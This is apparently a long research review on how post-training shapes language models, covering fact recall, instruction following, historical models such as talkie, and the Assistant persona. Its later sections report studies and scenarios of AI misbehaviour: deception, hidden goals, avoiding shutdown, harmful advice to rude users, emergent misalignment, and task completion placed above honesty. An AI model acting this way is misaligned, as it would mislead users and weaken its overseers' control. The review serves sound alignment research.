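These results come from small base models trained on invented facts, and the effect depends on earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 60.3% on the "- Capital of X:" prompt after training on statements alone. This dependence may explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. Large assistants have already been trained on a huge variety of questions, so the main obstacles to recall are the rarity of a fact and the direction in which it is queried.

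### Facts a model half knows

Whether a model knows a fact is also a matter of degree. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a PaLM 2 base model each question under ten different few-shot prompts. For 24% of the questions, the model's most likely answer was right under every prompt. For another 36%, which they classed as unknown, it never produced the right answer, even with 16 random samples per prompt. For the remaining 40%, it produced the right answer only some of the time.

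Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how fast a model learns such facts. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary that gives each term a numerical identifier (ataxia is HP:0001251). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 pairs of terms and identifiers for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data), with five wordings of each question. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted a fact as latent if at least one was right.

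The model's most likely answer was correct for 2.8% of terms at the start and 71.9% after 20 epochs. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others. Latent facts took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, compared with 11.4 for the others. Learning peaked in epoch 2 for latent facts, at 21.1% per epoch, and in epoch 4 for the others, at 9.7%. Latent facts that appeared in at least 10% of samples took about one epoch to learn, while those that appeared less often took 3.4.

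The starting model was already post-trained, so these rates may not carry over exactly to a base model. Fifty samples will also miss some weak traces of knowledge. Still, the identifiers are nearly arbitrary, so a model has little chance of working one out. They are similar in this way to random codes, which a model can be taught without excess description length detecting it.

Training on a second vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, also changed the model's answers for terms outside the training set. After training on 400 terms, the model went from wrong to right on the identifiers for 22 of 379 others. Most of those 22 belonged to the small group of terms for which it had latent knowledge. Of 43 terms that the model answered correctly at the start, it got 24 wrong at some later point, and this was much more likely for terms left out of training.

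### How new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues had found similar damage in 2024 while testing a common worry, that fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model hallucinate, meaning state falsehoods as fact. They varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size and tested the model on other questions. Their results fit a simple equation:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

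Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the same share for unknown facts. The formula predicts 44.2% accuracy when the model has fully learned a training set of only known facts, and 36.4% when it has fully learned an even mix of known and unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly, so stopping after 5 to 10 epochs avoided nearly all the harm. In the worst case, training on only unknown facts for 50 epochs reduced accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered to 55.8%, compared with 95.6% with early stopping.

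Training on facts the model already knew improved its recall of other facts. Overall accuracy was highest, at 43.6%, after training on facts for which the model's top answer was correct under some prompts but not others, compared with 40.5% after training on facts for which it was always correct.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage to recall in newer Qwen and Llama models. Training on 8,000 facts the model already knew and 8,000 it didn't first raised its accuracy on other well-known facts to 93%, then lowered it by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training data contained only known facts.

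Kaplan and colleagues taught models up to a million invented places and their countries. Learning names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, reduced accuracy on real places by as much as 39 points. Random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee reduced it by at most 4, although the model learned them just as completely. This is evidence against a popular explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches a habit of answering without knowing, because any unknown fact should then do the same harm.

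The damage therefore comes mainly from interference between similar names. In the paper's simplified model of memory, each subject has an internal vector k, and one training step on a new fact changes the scores of possible answers for an old subject by

change = (push towards the new answer) × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

The second factor is the inner product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. This explains why models lose old facts, but not why they guess in the first place, which a separate statistical theory addresses.

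Penalizing the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier snapshot cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples first improved recall, then worsened it, leaving factual accuracy 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below the base model's.

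### Base and post-trained models compared from inside

Output tests can't show whether post-training rearranges what a model has stored. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of base models with those of versions trained with SFT only and Instruct versions that had gone through full post-training. Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They examined where the models store knowledge, how they represent truth and refusal, and what controls their confidence.

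To locate knowledge, they paired true statements with false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Four labelled examples in the prompt led the model to answer TRUE or FALSE. They ran the false statement many times, each time replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the true statement, and recorded log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. A large rise in this value marks a layer and token that carry the relevant knowledge. Averaging the results over many pairs gives a map of the layers and token positions that carry knowledge.

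Post-training barely changed the maps. For Llama, the correlation between base and post-trained maps was at least 0.97 on every dataset, including one built from facts in the SFT data. Mistral's results were similar, except for an SFT model on one set of statements, most of which it misjudged. The team set the lower half of the values in the maps to zero, so smaller changes would not show up.

Hidden states from the base model nearly always worked when moved into its post-trained descendants, but states from the descendants often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

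Du and colleagues computed a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction was very similar in all versions of a model. The base model's direction classified statements as true or false in the Llama Instruct model about as well as that model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers between TRUE and FALSE as well as its own direction did. The tests used simple statements with a forced choice, so they concern how a model represents truth and provide little evidence about how often it tells the truth.

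They built a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, but the base and post-trained models' directions differed. Llama Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's left it at 95%. However, adding the base direction did make the Llama SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, and removing it from the small Qwen1.5-0.5B cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing that model's own direction. The finding that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models is therefore less consistent than the result for truth.

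Post-training is known to change a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the token it chooses. Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain this change. These are units in the last layer that, much like temperature, make the whole distribution sharper or flatter with little effect on the order of the tokens. The team picked ten of these neurons in each model. In five comparisons of a base model with a descendant, 8 to 10 of the ten were the same, with nearly identical weights. They conclude that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence, and they do not identify what does. Their comparison covers only weights, so post-training could still change how strongly the same neurons fire.

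### When a fact has to be taught

A model's answers can change with further training even if the facts it has stored do not. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tracked individual test questions through nearly 30 cases of further training. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. An average score can hide these changes because equal losses and gains cancel out.

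Instruction tuning produced low to moderate losses, where moderate means 10–20% of questions. Losses were highest in culture and general knowledge, and gains were largest in mathematics. Larger models lost less. Harmon and colleagues warn that a lost answer may reflect failed elicitation, and that a gain often reflects better elicitation. One mathematics model lost many answers mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text.

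Typical post-training appears to leave most of a model's factual knowledge in place but change how easily the model recalls particular facts, sometimes for the worse. Before trying to teach a fact, a developer can check whether the model already knows it by sampling many answers, varying the question, letting the model reason first, or supplying text like the original source. If the right answer appears, light training on facts the model half knows may be enough for it to give that answer reliably.

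A fact that appears under none of these conditions probably has to be taught. Such facts include events after the training data ends, private records and many obscure identifiers. Adding a handful of question-answer pairs late in training is a poor way to teach them, because the model learns slowly and gets worse at recalling similar facts. In the biography experiments, it worked better to reword each fact many times and mix in question-answer text early. For facts with no latent trace in the model, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that it may be better to have the system look them up and put them in the prompt, without changing the weights.

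## Following instructions and answering in conversation

To reply well to "Explain tides to a ten-year-old in under 80 words", a model has to do three things. It has to understand the instruction, so that an explanation of tides becomes more likely than one of volcanoes. It has to treat the instruction as a request to carry out rather than as text to continue, for example with more exercises. And it has to keep to the form of a conversation by writing only its own turn, then stopping, and by obeying constraints such as the word limit.

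A base model mostly understands instructions, but whether it follows them depends heavily on the prompt and even on the sampling settings. It is weakest at the form of the response, especially stopping, handling follow-up questions and keeping to exact limits.

### What a base model makes of an instruction

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found a way to test understanding apart from behaviour. They drew two random examples from a set of instructions with good responses, and checked whether a model gave the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction:

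P(response | instruction) > P(other response | instruction).

The base model Llama-2-7B gave the correct response a higher probability than an irrelevant one in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, it was 74.5% before fine-tuning and 74.3% after. These figures probably understate how well the models match responses to instructions, because the probability of a whole response falls with its length, so a long correct response can get a lower probability than a short irrelevant one.

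A base model can pass this test and still never answer, because another continuation may be much more likely, such as the list of exercises in the apology letter example. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) also reports base models repeating the question, adding background to it, or giving rambling, unhelpful answers.

### Changing only the prompt

Lin and colleagues studied which words post-training changes. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, a post-trained model, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt plus everything the chat model had written so far, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

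Post-training most affected tokens that set the style of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry", "Remember", and words that open a list. The tokens that stated facts were mostly the base model's first choice already. The base and post-trained models also differed more at the start of an answer than later on.

This method makes the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because the chat model has already written the beginning of every answer. In a 250-token answer, about 56 tokens would differ from the base model's first choice, and one early difference can turn an answer into another list of questions. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

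Still, the comparison suggested that a good prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL. It describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant and gives three questions with example answers. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, lists its points where that is suitable, and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 scored the results for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

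| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Official post-trained version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.57 | 4.36 |

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. When the example answers were plain, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.32 and its answers averaged 87 words, compared with 200 under URIAL. GPT-4's scores may therefore reflect length and polish as well as helpfulness.

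Later results for URIAL were less favourable. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on more base models, including the GPT-4 base model. They used MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, post-trained | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
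| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched post-training on first answers for only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already used. It fell far behind on follow-ups, partly because each of its examples contains only one exchange. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, and a longer prompt raised it to 6.71, still a full point below the post-trained model. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

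Zhao and colleagues also found that the sampling settings explained much of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues had used temperature 0 and a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At a high temperature the base model did much worse, while the post-trained version did about equally well at every setting. So post-training adds reliability, among other things. The good answer is already near the top of the base model's distribution, but random sampling often misses it.

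### Training on answers without questions

If a base model can already match responses to instructions, fine-tuning may only need to show it what responses look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by deleting every instruction from the 1,030 examples in the larger version of the *LIMA* dataset. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on the responses alone and another on the full instruction-response pairs, then used a language model to judge which copy's answers were better. They corrected for length, and a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good.

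The untuned base model won 2.4% of comparisons and the response-only model won 43.3%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. Little of this gain seems to come from responses that begin by restating the question, which would let the model infer the missing instruction. Fewer than 10% of responses did so, and removing the restatements left OLMo's win rate at about 43%. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with meaningless letters also made little difference.

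Example answers without their questions also work nearly as well as full examples in a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's three examples and kept the answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on first answers, against 6.99 with both. Keeping the questions and removing the answers gave 5.90, which is worse than using no examples (6.52). Correct pairing still helps somewhat. Mismatching the questions and answers cut the score to 5.04, and in a prompt with six examples, correct pairs beat answers alone by 0.4 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

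Hewitt and colleagues then trained models on responses that would be wrong for almost any other request. They trained one only on 571 poems with their titles and another only on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The table gives their win rates against the same model tuned on *LIMA*.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
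| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems wrote an ordinary prose answer when asked how the US states got their names. The mathematics model also answered general questions in prose, but often ended with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. It used the full mathematical style only for questions that resembled its training data. The chess model was the exception and answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce the same few opening moves whatever the prompt, because nearly all chess games start with them.

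To see how simple the change could be, they wrote one by hand. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a factor from three rules and rescales the results to sum to 1:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P_rules(token).

One rule steadily raises the probability of ending the response as it gets longer, another lowers the probability of tokens already used, and a third changes the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. Together, the rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4% without any training. Removing the ending rule cut the win rate to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others, so a large part of what the base model lacks is the ability to end a response at the right point.

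A win rate of 24% is still poor, and the opponent was a small model tuned on about a thousand examples. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and consider only one really good. Their 15 words also included "I", "We" and "should", because the base model often used these to start a needless refusal. Llama-2 may have picked up that habit from chatbot text on the web, in which case these light interventions may be bringing out behavior it learned from earlier assistants' output. OLMo's developers did not deliberately add instruction data to its pretraining, but it was also trained on text from the modern web.

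### From a thousand examples to the full pipeline

*LIMA* fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, most of them written by people answering other people. About 750 were popular posts from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote another 200 in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of leading assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. In a closer check of 50 answers, 44 met the prompt's requirements.

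Those examples contained no conversations. LIMA could still refer back to earlier turns, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test was small, but the effect was large, and it suggests that the model needed to learn the form of a longer conversation much more than a new skill.

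Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had used the full pipeline a year earlier, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning against the reward model used another 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

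The largest InstructGPT has 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, but the contractors preferred its outputs 85% of the time. They still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3. The smaller model can't have known more, so the preference shows how much of GPT-3's ability ordinary prompts failed to bring out.

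InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3. It made up information in 21% of cases on tasks that required it to use only the text provided, such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed some instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although the fine-tuning data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting.

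### A model from before chatbots

The evidence so far can't rule out that base models learn to follow instructions from chatbot text in their training data. A model trained only on text written before chatbots existed gives a better test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter base model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. No document from that period contains a conversation with an AI assistant, though many contain letters, recipes, interviews and questions with answers.

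Talkie's developers post-trained it in three stages. First, they fine-tuned it on instruction–response pairs extracted from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they generated prompts for summaries, direct questions and longer conversations, had talkie respond, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for direct preference optimisation. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6 to smooth out remaining faults.

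During talkie's preference stage, the judge's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The starting value suggests that the old manuals alone had produced a rather poor assistant. The finished assistant is still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 263 prompts from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, after removing prompts that didn't suit a historical model. Under strict marking, talkie followed 22.6% of the individual instructions. The modern post-trained models that the K2 team compared scored above 91 on the full test.

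A model can reply in the form of a conversational answer without carrying out the instruction. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post on the model's release, Willison (2026) asked talkie to generate an SVG (a modern image format written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied, in one polite and complete turn, that such an SVG "was generated in 1860". The model could not have known the format, but it also treated the request as a topic to discuss.

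Tuning brought out a lot of knowledge. Luo and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of talkie a direct question about each of 719 historical events before 1931, including the year it happened. The base model gave the right year and some other correct detail for 2.9% of the events, and the tuned model did so for 34.5%. Some of these facts may have come from the encyclopedia entries used in fine-tuning, but the more likely reason for most of the gain is that the base model often didn't respond to the question with an answer.

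Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture and learned from 260 billion tokens of web pages. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar on language understanding and simple arithmetic. Talkie's base model did better than the twin on questions about the years 1831 to 1930. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked which of several answers each model assigned the highest probability. Talkie's base model was correct on 39.5% of fill-in-the-gap questions and 44.0% of knowledge and inference questions, compared with 18.2% and 34.1% for the twin.

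These comparisons are between base models, so they don't show whether web text makes a model easier to turn into an assistant. The three models talkie-lm released include a tuned talkie but no tuned twin. The natural next experiment would be to train the twin on the same manuals and with the same judge.

Modern influence entered talkie at several points. Some later documents slipped past the date filter, so the model has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. That leak matters for tests of historical knowledge, but it is unlikely to have taught the model how chatbots answer. The judge is a more serious problem. It couldn't directly add new words to the model, because it only chose among talkie's own responses, but its choices rewarded answers that fit its own standards. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter talkie came out of this stage answering in listicles. The score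 of 3.4 came from the same judge, so it partly measures how well talkie had learned to produce answers that this judge rates highly. In the last stage, Claude took part in the conversations. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical base models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues kept modern language out of the responses they used to fine-tune TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1913. They built every response from a historical document, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. Claude wrote the instructions for these 1,000 examples, and the team added 30 dialogues from sources such as catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates.

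TypewriterLM did fairly well against GPT-1900, a similar historical model fine-tuned on responses that modern models wrote freely. A language model judge preferred TypewriterLM's answer 46.5% of the time. However, TypewriterLM had the advantage of being more than twice as large, and modern models still helped write its instructions and select its examples. Even so, a model can learn to answer in conversation from human text of the 19th century, without copying a chatbot's answers. Neither talkie nor TypewriterLM has yet shown that such a model can become a good assistant without modern help.

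### What a little data selects, and what keeps improving

A base model already seems able to answer a request in a single turn and then stop. A prompt can bring out this behavior, as can fine-tuning on a thousand responses without instructions or even on a collection of poems. More data of the same kind adds little. *LIMA* found that ChatGPT's ratings of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers did not improve when a set of Stack Exchange training examples was increased up to 16-fold, but did improve with more varied prompts and better responses.

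Prompting works less well for longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on the same examples, using from 3 to 4,000 of them. With good data, the two did about equally well on first answers. On follow-ups, fine-tuning was clearly better, and prompting did worse than giving the base model no examples. The prompted model seems to copy the pattern of its examples too closely. Since 30 dialogues made such a difference to LIMA, fine-tuning for conversation also looks more like selecting a format than teaching a skill, though a prompt alone selects it poorly.

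A larger training set did help TypewriterLM follow strict constraints, but it did not improve general answer quality. Luo and colleagues also trained a version on 287,860 examples, with instructions from a generator built on their own base model. On the IFEval prompts, the version trained on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, while the version trained on the larger set did significantly worse on only one. Against GPT-1900, however, the larger set gave a win rate of 42.0%, compared with 46.5% for the small one. A judge comparing two pleasant answers can easily overlook a broken word limit, which the program that scores IFEval will catch.

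Feedback on a model's own outputs also keeps improving it after it has learned the format by imitation. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time to a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and talkie's rating rose by 1.4 points during its preference stage. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy on tasks with right answers continues to rise with thousands more examples.

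This evidence doesn't show whether post-training teaches a model to obey constraints or makes an existing ability more reliable. For example, a base model may be unable to count words while writing, or it may do so in only a few samples out of a hundred. A program can check the word count, so measuring pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds) on a base model trained without instruction data would help distinguish the two cases.

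## The Assistant character

In a chat transcript, the model writes the text after the assistant marker by predicting what one character would say next. A base model can write lines for almost any speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to represent what each character wants and knows.

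Researchers use the term "persona" for a speaker that a model can simulate in this way. The Assistant is the persona of a helpful AI. A prompt such as URIAL can bring out this persona in a base model, and post-training makes it the default.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that people should not confuse a model like GPT-3 with the characters in its text. The model is a simulator, rather like a set of physical laws, and the characters are what it simulates. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds made a similar case in "Role play with large language models" (2023), suggesting that a chatbot never fully commits to one character, so regenerating an answer can bring out a different character that also fits the conversation so far. In "the void" (2025), nostalgebraist, also a pseudonym, pointed out that when researchers first prompted base models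 to be an AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text hardly described one.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues turned these ideas into a theory, the persona selection model. It holds that a network learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. The theory also allows post-training to add new skills. For example, no persona in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach the model that the Assistant knows it.

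On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Training on response y to prompt x works roughly like Bayesian updating:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona).

Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent, honest programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that these programmers would put a security hole in a simple program 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. After the model is trained on one example with such a hole, the probabilities become 20%, 60% and 20%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this view is too strong.

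The theory explains emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States has 38 states.

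In public discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The authors replied that the training examples look deliberate, and that the theory predicts only more malicious behaviour than before. In an example with invented numbers, the probability of malice rises from 1% to 20%, though carelessness remains the most likely explanation. But the critic also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and most of the paper's evidence was already known.

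Some of that evidence comes from ordinary behaviour. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers prefilled a Claude Opus 4 response with a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model named paperclip production as the goal, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but the pretraining text contains many such stories.

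Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity, also finds that the Assistant reuses representations learned in pretraining. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found a direction in models' hidden states that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to strengthen or weaken those traits after post-training.

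Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones. Post-training adds some features, often for behaviours such as refusal, though in one study the new ones made up under 1% of the total.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Even a complete understanding of the Assistant might not be enough to predict what the system will do. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals.

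An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that picks which persona speaks. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

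One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. In the prompt, a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the model continues the user's message. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it favoured the side with the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

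Post-training had therefore changed more than what the Assistant says. This means the network is no longer purely a predictor of pretraining text, but it doesn't show that the network has hidden goals, since the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. Without chat formatting, post-trained models usually behave much like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" this way, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook file.

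### Choosing a character or reshaping it

The most important objection in the discussion was that months of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may distort the character instead of selecting a better version of it. The critic pointed to AI 2027, a scenario in which developers first train an honest, helpful character and then train it heavily to act on its own. The character gradually stops treating convenient falsehoods as lies and starts to put finishing the task above honesty. Habits that began as means, such as gathering resources, become goals in themselves.

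The authors asked whether these goals would belong to the Assistant or to the network. The critic answered that they would be the Assistant's throughout, but the distinction makes less sense as the network becomes less like a text predictor. The authors then compared this to mammals' forelimbs, which share an origin but have become very different. Similarly, something descended from the Assistant could remain after long training while resembling no character in the pretraining data.

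The paper accepts that much larger post-training runs could make the theory less accurate. It reports no noticeable sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Another reader suggested that GPT-4o may already have learned ways of keeping users engaged that no persona in its pretraining data had.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments that challenge the theory. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

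A second experiment, with Kimi-K2.6, used harmless quirks to test which characters most influence the Assistant. In the training stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. A second dataset swapped the two quirks. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. The pattern largely held in a base model fine-tuned on the same stories, where a few-shot prompt for a helpful character brought out the helpful characters' quirk and a prompt for a dismissive character brought out the dismissive characters' quirk.

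The stories were about humans and gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. Fine-tuning seems to have attached a new habit to a general type, the helpful adviser, which includes the Assistant. That fits the claim that the Assistant shares its representations with human characters. But it is hard to describe as selecting an existing persona, because pretraining is unlikely to have supplied one that mentions bees when told not to do something. In the base model, the effect was much weaker when the stories were mixed with text similar to the pretraining data.

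### Training on documents about AI

If the Assistant draws on what the model has read about AI, changing that reading should change the character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was synthetic articles, stories and papers about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

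| Pretraining data | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question in the first column had thousands of matching documents, so the second column is the better test. There, the good examples still had a large effect and the bad ones had none.

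The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The added documents lowered the average score across seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

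OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, but received no safety training.

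On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two document-trained models mostly scored about the same, and each scored at least as well as the third. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Reading about AI misbehaviour may therefore have made the subject more prominent without teaching the model whether to behave that way.

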